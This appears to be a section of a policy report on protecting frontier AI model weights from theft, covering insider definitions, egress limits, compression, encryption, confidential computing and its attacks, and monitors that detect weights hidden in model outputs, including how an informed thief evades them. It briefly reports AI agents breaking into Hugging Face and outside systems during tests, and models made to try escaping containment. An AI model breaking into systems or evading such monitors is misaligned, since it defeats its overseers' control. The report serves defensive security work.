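Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as one who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. A basic insider has neither. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends only on access, so the researcher who can request a copy is "sophisticated" even if she knows nothing about hacking. RAND's third security level, by contrast, is meant to withstand some insiders with real access.

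Anthropic gave two reasons. It argued that stolen weights account for little of the danger that amateurs will use AI to make such weapons. It also argued that the dangers from a model able to do a junior researcher's work do not depend on theft.

Critics made several objections:

- Outsiders cannot tell how many employees can request access. If most technical staff can, the exclusion covers most of the people best placed to steal.
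- Criminal groups remain within the standard, and a common way for them to get in is to take over an employee's account. A company can hardly resist such a group if it cannot resist the employee whose access the group has taken.
- Thieves may want a model for other reasons, such as its commercial value. Once it spreads, people who want weapons can use it too.
- The timing suggests that Anthropic may have been unable to meet the earlier standard.

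The second objection is the strongest, because two-person approval and short access times work against both a dishonest employee and an intruder using an honest employee's account, which makes the two problems hard to separate in practice. The first objection would be easy to answer with a number. The last is a suspicion that outsiders cannot check, because Anthropic has not published the audits that would settle it.

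The standard covers corporate espionage teams, and *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* takes these to include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which also supply cloud services. One reply was that the May change had excluded this threat. The critic's side answered that "insiders" normally means a company's own employees and perhaps its contractors, not the staff of its data centre suppliers.

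The dispute is about what Anthropic promised to demonstrate. The company does have a check on insiders with access, because its two-person control applies to them. But it also listed "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among the things it still had to reduce, and it did not say how many there were or whether any affected the weights.

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a rewrite from February, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but the earlier definitions of basic and sophisticated insiders no longer set the standard for future models. For AI that could automate the work of large research teams, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive, could not use it to cause a catastrophe. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic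 does not commit to such industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The company's notes on versions 3.1 to 3.3 mention no change concerning insiders, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

### What the controls cost

If the 50 people in the example make a total of 500 requests a year, and each request takes 15 minutes of an approver's time and half an hour of waiting, they use 375 hours a year, or about a fifth of one person's working year. That is a small burden for a large developer. The delay will matter more when a training run fails at night and expensive machines stand idle. A rota of approvers covering all hours would avoid most of that delay without emergency exceptions.

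Stricter isolation is much more burdensome. Anthropic (2026) reported in its published safety goals that it initially doubted isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. It has since built prototypes to test how much such extreme security would reduce productivity, but has given no figure.

Monitoring has drawbacks that are harder to measure. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. These records could expose a recruited employee early, but they could also reveal who has been complaining about safety, even though the company's policy promises staff an anonymous way to report breaches. The reporting channel should therefore stay outside the monitoring system, and it should take two people to open any one employee's records. Reading private messages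 is much harder to justify than logging every access to weights.

Nationality is a poor warning sign, even though Ding and Li are both Chinese nationals. If a developer employs 300 people from one country and one of them is a thief, suspecting all of them is unfair to the other 299 and leaves thieves from other countries unwatched. Screening by nationality would have missed the North Korean workers, who claimed to be Americans. Staff with relatives abroad may also be the most likely targets of coercion, and they will hesitate to report a threat to an employer that already distrusts them. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022 after critics complained of bias. Applying the same controls to everyone with the same access is fairer and catches more thieves.

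Of the drawbacks of requiring approval, approval by habit is the most likely to undo the protection. An approver who has seen hundreds of honest requests and no dishonest ones will tend to stop reading them. If approvers let through one bad request in ten, a thief with no accomplice has a 10 per cent chance of success on the first attempt. That is five times the chance that a randomly assigned request would reach a single accomplice. The company can measure how often approvers miss bad requests by submitting false ones with an obvious fault, such as a destination that does not match the stated test, and counting how many get through. If fewer people have a reason to ask for the file, each approver will have fewer requests and more time to read them.

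## How can weight files be protected when credentials have failed?

A developer can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights, keep few copies of the file, and release the decryption key only to approved software on known hardware. These measures don't depend on knowing who is logged in, so they still work against an intruder with a valid credential. They mostly delay theft, and the length of the delay can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

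### How long a theft takes

A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, if each parameter is stored in one byte. Copying the file takes about 22 hours over a connection capped at 100 megabits a second, and about 93 days if the cap is 1 megabit a second.

Replacing credentials stretches this further. In the FlipIt example, resets every 10 days held an intruder who broke in every 30 days to one sixth of the time. If that intruder can resume the transfer after each break-in, 93 days of copying take about 18 months. In general,

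time to steal the file = file size ÷ (egress limit × share of time in control × compression)

where compression is the factor by which the thief shrinks the file first. The egress limit and the intruder's share of control multiply each other, so halving both makes the theft take four times as long. Fourfold compression cancels that gain and cuts the 18 months to about four and a half.

The rule holds only if copying takes much longer than one stay in the network. At 100 megabits per second, the thief can usually finish copying within one stay, so replacing credentials hardly slows the theft. At 1 megabit per second, even a full 10-day stay yields only 11 per cent of the uncompressed file, so the thief has to keep breaking in. Replacing credentials often therefore protects weights much more when there is a tight egress limit.

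The estimate also assumes that

- every way out of the network is under the limit
- the thief can use the whole allowance
- each new break-in leads back to the weights
- parts copied in different months still fit together.

An overlooked exit would make the theft much faster. If any of the other three assumptions is false, the theft takes longer or never finishes.

Making a theft take longer helps only if defenders are monitoring for it. Suppose they have a 1 per cent chance of noticing the transfer on each day of copying. A 22-hour theft would then go unnoticed 99 per cent of the time, and a 93-day theft 39 per cent of the time. Spreading those 93 days of copying over 18 months wouldn't change the 39 per cent figure, but it would require about 18 break-ins, each of which may set off a separate alarm.

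### How far a thief can shrink the file

Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, and the compressed version has to work immediately. A thief can compress a model further and repair the damage later with more training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much this helps. They compressed two small models that originally used 16 bits per parameter, retrained them briefly, and compared their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

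| Model | Original score | Bits per parameter after compression | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 56.5 | 2.03 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 56.5 | 1.15 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 70.5 | 3.01 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 70.5 | 2.26 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 70.5 | 1.52 | 48.5 |

If a file stores one byte per parameter, fourfold compression leaves 2 bits per parameter. Near that level, the smaller model lost one point and the larger one lost nine. The larger model got only a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain the difference. Fourfold compression therefore seems realistic for a thief who can do the repair training, though the stolen model may be somewhat worse than the original.

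The paper also suggests that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold. That figure is based on how closely the decompressed weights matched the originals, not on full tests of the decompressed model's abilities. Nobody has published such a test on a model with a trillion parameters, so a developer should set its egress limit on the assumption that a stolen copy could be several times smaller than the original file.

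Brown and colleagues tried to make weights harder to compress through extra training, but this made compression only 3 to 10 per cent harder. They also tested having the server regularly transform the weights so that the model's answers stay the same but parts copied at different times no longer fit together. They could easily undo this for a single layer, but recovering a whole model was much harder. This defence may delay a thief, but a developer shouldn't count on it.

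### Egress limits and the traffic they must let through

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains the reasoning behind egress limits. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have stolen more than that over its network, whichever password, software flaw or forged token they used.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold its weights. The controls restrict outgoing data and let its security systems block unusual traffic. The company expected the limits to become low enough over time that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to remove weights undetected. The announcement gives no rate, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for Anthropic. Anthropic reported, as a side benefit, that setting the limits forced it to learn how data leaves its systems.

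The limit should run on separate network equipment, managed by administrators who have no other role in handling weights, so that the intruder cannot change it. It should also cap the total transferred over a week or a month, because a thief who stays just under a speed limit can still take a great deal. Moving a model to another data centre needs an exception, which should require two-person authorisation and name the destination. A network limit does not prevent someone from physically removing a disk.

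A public service can't work under a very tight limit on outgoing data. Brown and colleagues assumed 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text. At their estimate of 240,000 bits per user, the service would send 3 terabytes a day, or an average of 278 megabits a second. A limit of 1 megabit a second would be enough for only about 360,000 such users. A developer can therefore set a tight limit for stored weights and research machines, but needs a looser one for the machines that serve customers.

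*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing answers so that limits on outgoing data can be lowered without cutting customers off. This works because text usually compresses much better than weights. In the paper's stricter design, the most capable model never writes to customers. It sends a few bits in reply to questions from a weaker model, which writes the full answer. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the machines that produce images and speech from those that hold the language model, so that the most valuable weights sit behind a connection that carries only text.

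### Fewer copies and fewer people who can read them

An egress limit around one group of machines doesn't protect a copy stored elsewhere. RAND's list of controls for model weights includes a central inventory of models in use, storage on secure servers instead of local devices, and isolation of that storage from outside connections. A useful inventory would record where each copy is, who is responsible for it, why it exists and when to delete it. It should include fine-tuned versions, since they contain nearly everything that made the original valuable.

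RAND also recommends regular backups, but each one is another copy to protect. A developer could keep one or two encrypted backups and store the decryption keys somewhere else.

A register lists only the copies that people made through approved tools. But programs also leave temporary files, and a crash can write a machine's memory to disk. OpenAI at first missed one saved version when it shut down its research models in July 2026. Staff should therefore search storage for large unregistered files.

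Staff can also use a model through a service that runs it for them, so they don't need to read the weight file. This works well for asking the model questions but badly for studying its inner workings. If a tool lets a researcher run her own code beside the weights, she, or an intruder in her session, has much the same access as with a copy of the file. The service should instead offer researchers a fixed set of measurements and limit how much data each one returns.

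Even a model's plain answers reveal a little about its weights. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered a model's exact final layer using only its API. That layer is a small part of the model, and imitations trained on a model's answers usually perform considerably worse than the original. The larger weakness is that the machine running the model must hold the weights, so an intruder who takes over that machine can reach them without using the API.

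### Encryption and its limits

Encryption protects a file on a stolen disk or in a misplaced backup. In a common arrangement, a data key encrypts the weights and a master key encrypts the data key. The master key stays in a hardware security module, a device that uses keys but does not export them. To load the model, a server sends the module a request to decrypt the data key. The module checks that the server is authorised and then returns the decrypted key.

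An intruder who controls an authorised server can make the same request. They may not need to, because a server has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. Methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for large models. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that while a model runs on an ordinary server, its weights are unencrypted in memory and on the connections between chips. Anyone who controls the server's operating system can read them there.

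After an intrusion, a company may want to encrypt the file again with a new key and destroy the old one. Whether this helps depends on what the intruder already has.

| What the intruder has | Effect of changing the key |
|---|---|
| The encrypted file only | Destroying the old key means the intruder can never steal it and read the copy |
| The old key only | The key won't open the newly encrypted file, but still opens any old backup |
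| The encrypted file and its key | None |
| An unencrypted copy | None |

Encryption can protect the weight file the company still holds. If an intruder has already taken an unencrypted copy, they can read it without a key, so encrypting the company's file or changing its key does not protect that copy.

Companies often rotate only the master key, re-encrypting the short data key and leaving the large weight file unchanged. This is reasonable for routine maintenance, but an intruder who has the data key could still open the file. After a break-in, the company should make a new data key, re-encrypt the weights with it and delete every copy encrypted with the old key.

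### Releasing the key only to approved software

Confidential computing protects weights while a model is running. The processor encrypts the memory of one virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) with keys that the host computer can't obtain, and the GPU, the chip that does most of the model's calculations, extends the protection to its own work. The developer can then make the decryption key depend on attestation:

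1. Two people approve a version of the software that runs the model, and a key service stores its fingerprint.
2. A server starts the software in a protected virtual machine, and the processor measures what it has loaded.
3. The key service sends a random value. The processor signs a report that contains this value and the software's fingerprint, and the GPU signs a report on its own state.
4. The key service checks both signatures against the makers' certificates and compares the fingerprint with its list.
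5. If everything matches, it sends the data key in a form that only this virtual machine can open.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link.

An intruder who has stolen the host administrator's password can stop the virtual machine but shouldn't be able to read its memory. If they alter the software, its fingerprint changes and the key service does not release the key.

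An intruder who exploits a flaw in approved software while the model is running gets inside the protected area. The key service is also an obvious target, because anyone who can edit its list of approved software can approve a program that copies the weights. Both risks are reasons to keep the approved software small and to leave out remote login and debugging tools.

Hardware protection depends on the GPU's generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that NVIDIA's H100 encrypts traffic between processor and GPU but leaves the GPU's own memory and the direct links between GPUs unencrypted. The next generation, which includes the B100 and B200, encrypts both. Outsiders have trouble checking how well these protections work because, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), parts of NVIDIA's design are embedded in the chips or available only as compiled programs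 without source code. The system also layers new protections over older components, which gives attackers more possible points of attack.

### What the protection does to speed

Asad and Grunseid ran the same workload on the same B200 machine with the protection on and off. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) made a similar comparison on a single H100 in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*.

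| Test | Source | Reduction in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Four B200s answering requests, tuned software | Asad and Grunseid | about 1.5% |
| Eight B200s answering requests, tuned software | Asad and Grunseid | about 3% |
| One B200, standard software | Asad and Grunseid | 35–39% |
| Eight B200s training a model | Asad and Grunseid | 10–13% |
| One H100, model with 7 billion parameters | Wang and colleagues | 15% |
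| One H100, model with 30 billion parameters | Wang and colleagues | 17% |

The H100 figures are the drop in tokens per second as a percentage of the unprotected speed. Wang and colleagues report 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because they divide by the lower, protected speed. Users also waited 21 to 27 per cent longer for an answer.

Most of the slowdown on the B200 came from how the software sent its commands. Each command to the GPU took about 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a synthetic test, producing one token for each of eight users took 181 commands, and protection lengthened that step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software recorded the whole step in advance and sent it as one command, protection lengthened it only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds. Tuning can't remove the slowdown in training, because it comes from encrypting the heavy traffic between GPUs.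 That slowdown would add very roughly 10 to 15 days to a 100-day training run.

Neither paper tested whether the protection holds. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing vendor and assumed the security, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, a check on start-up software, turned off. Still, an overhead of a few per cent is small for a company that serves its models on current hardware, and it no longer seems a good reason to leave weights readable by every host administrator.

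### Attacks on the protected hardware

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, monitored the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory with a device they built for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000. The same data written to the same place always looked the same when encrypted, and the team used these repetitions to recover an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. They could then sign false reports for any computer and present another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, so software passed every check while running without protection.

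Intel (2025) describes the work as an extension of WireTap, an attack on servers with an older type of memory, and considers all such physical attacks out of scope for its products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and announces no fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change the memory encryption in processors it has already sold.

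The attack needs physical access to a machine, but the machine doesn't have to belong to the developer. A thief could buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and use it to request the weights' decryption key. A key service that accepts any genuine Intel processor would release the key. Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only particular processors that the company knows to be in secure places. A stolen password alone wouldn't get the thief past the data centre's guards and cameras to one of those machines, though a bribed technician could still carry out the attack.

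Some attacks on GPUs need only software. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same parts of memory so often that it changes data stored nearby. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) relays a report that one such attack, GeForge, used a program on an RTX 3060 graphics card to take complete control of the host computer. The RTX 3060 is an older consumer card, and the result doesn't show that a B200 has the same weakness. It is still a good reason to keep other people's programs off any GPU that holds valuable weights.

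### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A server that answers customers has to send data out, however well its hardware is protected. An intruder who controls its software could hide pieces of the weights in innocent-looking answers, a technique called steganography, and collect them through ordinary customer accounts.

Brown and colleagues estimated how long this would take for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters of two bytes each. They assumed the thief controls 200,000 accounts and can hide data in a tenth of what those accounts receive. Their formula gives the following times.

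| Daily output to each account | Full file | File compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

With a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day, a text-only theft would succeed about once in 400 attempts for the full file and about 83 per cent of the time for the compressed version. Compressing the file to 1/32 of its size is extreme and would damage the model. The estimate also leaves out the chance that someone might notice the file being compressed on the victim's servers. The table still shows that a thief could send out far more data through a service offering speech or video than through one offering text.

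*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes repeating a server's work to detect whether it is hiding data in its output. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server chooses one using random numbers that it generates from a starting value called the seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the choice, and will sometimes get a different token if the server picked its tokens to carry hidden data.

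In one design, a gateway in front of the server logs each prompt, answer and seed. A separate, isolated server takes a random sample from the log, recalculates which tokens the seed should have produced, and reports differences to the security team. Checking an answer takes much less computing than generating it, because the checker already has the full text and can examine every position at once.

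Uncompromised servers' outputs also differ slightly, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of the additions changes with how busy the server is. In these experiments, about 2 per cent of tokens could reasonably have been different. The researchers therefore scored each difference on how plausibly rounding could explain it and on whether the chosen token was among the model's eight most likely.

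The researchers tested four models of 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts. With the largest model, a thief who wanted to stay unnoticed could use less than 0.5 per cent of the normal capacity for hidden data, so a one-terabyte theft that would otherwise take a day would take more than 200 days. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another. A service that checks a billion tokens a day would get 10 million false alarms a day at the higher rate and 100,000 at the lower, and no team could investigate even 100,000 one by one.

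### Adding up weak evidence

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a monitor that combines evidence from many answers into a single alarm. The monitor starts with a score of 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by a number above 1 if the answer contains a difference that rounding can't easily explain, and by a number below 1 if it doesn't.

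Suppose that one in ten answers from an honest server contains such a difference. At the strongest setting the method allows, the score is multiplied by 5.5 when an answer contains one and by 0.5 when it doesn't. The average factor for an honest server is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so its score does not grow on average. The alarm sounds if the score reaches 200. By Ville's inequality, an honest server's score, starting at 1, has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever doing so, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing for errors in measuring how often honest answers contain a difference, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1 per cent.

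The researchers simulated 1,000 streams of 250 answers for each of four models. They tested one thief who could not see the random numbers that the seed produces and one who could. The second thief can limit the changes to places where rounding might have caused the same difference.

| Model | Typical number of answers before the alarm, thief without the random numbers | Share of streams caught, thief with them (highest rate tested) |
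|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% |

The monitor caught the first thief in every stream and never raised a false alarm. The 2025 classifier, used as a simple alarm that sounded at the first "dangerous" token, missed this thief every time and went off in every honest stream. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine their scores, so this result counts against the simplest way of using them, not the whole design.

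The results for the better-informed thief are much less reassuring. That thief mostly escaped on the two models with the most rounding differences in honest use, which helped hide the theft. A developer could keep the random numbers on another machine and release each one only after the server has committed to the previous token. Rinberg and colleagues analyse this arrangement and find that it limits leaks more tightly, but it requires constant communication between the machines.

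The highest rate of leakage that went unnoticed on Qwen3-30B-A3B was 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, leaking a terabyte through the model's answers would take about 260 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400, or a few dozen answers. A thief who had already copied the encrypted weights could use the key to decrypt them. The serving software should therefore erase the data key from memory as soon as it has loaded the model, and the encrypted file needs an egress limit as much as an unencrypted one.

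The method's false-alarm guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and software resemble those used to measure the honest rate, so each software update may require a new measurement. The log must also be safe from tampering, and the thief must have no other way to send data out, such as through the timing of messages. The checking server needs its own copy of the weights, which adds an entry to the register.

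### After a copy has left

After a theft, the company still has to evict the intruder, who may come back for the rest of the file or for the next model. It also has to find out what was taken. Outgoing traffic records put an upper limit on how much data left, but the data may have been compressed. If 300 gigabytes left a system that held a one-terabyte model, the thief may have less than a third of the file, or all of it if it was compressed fourfold. Investigators also need to know which version was taken, whether the copy was encrypted, whether the intruder accessed the key, and whether they took the software that runs the model.

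A developer who finds a suspicious model has to show that it is the stolen one. Brown and colleagues tested a forensic watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to the weights that encodes a 128-bit message recording when and where a copy was made. Adding the watermark took a tenth of a second, and the full message survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. If each server's copy has its own message, the developer can also tell which copy leaked. The researchers did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark, and heavy compression might also damage it.

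The developer needs the suspect model's weights to read this watermark, and a thief who offers the model only through an API won't provide them. In that case, the developer can compare the two models' fingerprints, such as their answers to unusual prompts that the developer has kept secret. This evidence is weaker because a model trained on the original's answers may give similar ones.

Either kind of evidence can support a court order against a company that uses the model or a website that hosts it. In a trade secret case, a watermark would help show that the defendant received and used the file. Courts can do little about a foreign government or an anonymous group. Once many people have downloaded the file, removing it from one site only slows its spread.

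The developer should warn other AI developers, suppliers and government agencies before its investigation is complete. Other developers may have the same intruder in their networks, and the intruder may have got in through a supplier. Government agencies need to know what the model can do without its safeguards, since a thief can train it to stop refusing requests. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer could use its own copy to find the most serious ones first and report them to the companies that can fix them.

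The thief can also use the weights to search in private for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, and some of those prompts may work on the version that customers still use. The developer should watch for them and be ready to replace that version early. It will respond faster if, before any theft, it has tested the model without safeguards and decided whom to call.

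## What do developers promise, what does the law require, and who checks?

Nobody outside an AI company can see its egress limits or approval rules, so customers and governments have to rely on its written policies, its legal duties and the findings of independent reviewers to judge how well it protects its weights. By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published policies that cover weights, and laws in Europe and the United States had made parts of them mandatory. But no outsider appears to have published a test of whether any of the three could keep a capable intruder away from its weights.

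### Which attackers and which capabilities

All three companies test each new model for dangerous abilities and promise more security once those abilities cross a threshold.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, makes the most use of RAND's levels. Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its lists of measures. For a model that could greatly help people carry out cyberattacks, mass manipulation or attacks with weapons of mass destruction, Google recommends its own level, 2+, which adds measures to SL2 against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It recommends SL3 once its models have substantially sped up AI progress, and SL4 once a model could replace any of its AI research teams at about the same cost.

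Google sets the security level for weapons at 2+ because the people who would gain most from a model's help with them have modest means and probably lack an OC3 group's skill at stealing weights. This reasoning leaves out thieves who take the weights for another reason and then sell or publish them. For cyberattacks, Google accepts that well-funded states might want the model, but it expects automated defences to limit the harm and concludes that higher security would probably not be worth the "costs to innovation".

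In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 for two kinds of model. The first kind could do the work of the few experts who can develop new chemical or biological weapons, and the second could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 itself for either kind. For models with the weapons expertise, it promises protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures, and for models that could automate research, it promises ambitious security projects and closer monitoring of its own staff and systems.

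The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and also during development for models with "Critical" capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do at the Critical threshold.

The omission became urgent in August, when OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in its coming model Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had begun to strengthen weight encryption and restrict network access, and it paused work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. Later that month, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)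 reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

The other document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties and lists more of its controls. The table compares the three companies' policies.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers in scope | "Most attackers" | None named | At level 2+, insiders and well-resourced non-state groups |
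| Triggers for stronger protection | Help with chemical or biological weapons; automated research | High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation; faster or automated AI research |
| RAND levels | SL4, as advice to the industry | None | 2+, SL3 and SL4, as advice to the field |
| Credentials and access | Security key, second person's approval and expiring permission, under ASL-3 | Multifactor login, approval by several people, detailed logs | Access management; at SL3, measures to stop one person acting alone |
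| Insiders | Plans to search central records of critical work for worrying behaviour | Screening, training and monitoring for unusual activity | Background and identity checks; a team for insider risk |
| Outside review | Required in some cases; yearly check of procedures | Security audits and certification; outside experts "may" advise | Where "required or appropriate" |

None of these policies sets a deadline for revoking a stolen credential or a test for deciding that an intruder is gone. The companies may have such rules internally, and publishing the details could help an intruder. Naming the attackers they plan to resist would carry less risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* asked OpenAI to name them, because otherwise outsiders cannot tell whether a particular theft would mean the company had broken its promise.

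### How firm the promises are

Google's own rules let it develop and release a model with less than the recommended security if it judges the protection adequate, for example because it matches what other companies give similar models. If every developer protected its weights equally badly, all of them could pass this comparison.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to pause if it could not put the necessary protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. GovAI notes that version 3.0 of the policy dropped this requirement and turned SL4 into a recommendation, but did not lower any existing protection. Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued.

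That argument is weaker for weight security than for other precautions, because a developer that guards its weights makes them harder to steal whatever its rivals do. The argument has some force when several companies have similar models, since a thief can choose the least protected one, but little when one company is clearly ahead. For the latter case, Anthropic still promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.

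Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by July 2027, but it also thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates are right, its systems could gain that ability months before the security work is finished. The company describes such security targets as public goals, not hard commitments, and warns that it cannot guarantee a given level of protection against future attackers.

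OpenAI tightened its training rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and cuts off the whole group of machines at the network level. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to get out. These measures are meant to contain the models, but a human thief with access to the same machines would also have trouble sending out a weight file. The post describes current practice, which OpenAI can change.

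### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and the machines they run on. A company can show that it complies by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025.

The code's safety and security chapter covers weights more specifically than the other legal texts do. Signatories must state which attackers they intend to resist, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. The chapter lists controls such as encryption, background checks, regular reviews of who has access, and a register of every place that holds the weights. Signatories may replace a listed control with another that achieves the same aim. They must also report a serious security breach, including theft of weights, within five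 days of learning of it.

The code also requires a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, and defines that term as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice" (quoted in METR's 2025 sample framework for developers). A regulator could use that wording to demand more each year, but a company could also dispute its meaning for a long time. The security headings in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* closely follow the code's list. That document is a public summary, so OpenAI may name its expected attackers in the full version.

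Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. It does not specify which controls they must use. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

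SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but it counts stolen weights as such an incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed counting any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights. That would be a clear improvement, because the warning would come before anyone was hurt.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. It also relies on a published framework instead of a list of controls, but it shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours. Illinois will also require audits starting in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own policy, which the public can't. But a company with a vague policy can pass the audit with weak protection.

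### What outsiders have checked

OpenAI reports that it undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits and has ISO 27001 certification. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, independent accountants test whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Both involve outside reviewers, who can catch neglected basics such as accounts that stay open after people leave. But they were designed for organisations of every kind, and passing them doesn't show that a company could keep out a state hacking group or remove one that had already got in.

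After seeing unpublished material, METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The review did not cover weight security, which Anthropic described in an appendix to the same February report. No outside review of that appendix appears to be public.

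Anthropic's policy requires a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the report omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Companies have especially good reasons to leave out security details, so reviewers with access to those details would be useful well before that threshold. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review earlier. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, the trust had not done so. Anthropic will also hire an outside firm about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether they worked.

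Anthropic promises to show the complete reports to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out too much. But these employees depend on the company for their jobs, and few will be experts in removing intruders.

The August report also described a failure of access control. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. It reported that nobody took any weights. That is plausible for a stolen API key, but the only public evidence is Anthropic's own statement.

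OpenAI's account of the July incident has the same weakness, because METR's review did not cover the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomes the new 2+ level but finds that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

Outside evaluators may get more access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced plans for METR to review the incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during tests. Anthropic has also committed to placing independent evaluators inside the company. They could check weight security without publishing anything useful to a thief. For example, they could play an intruder with one stolen session and report only whether they reached the weights and how long the company took to remove the intruder.

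### Preparing for SL5

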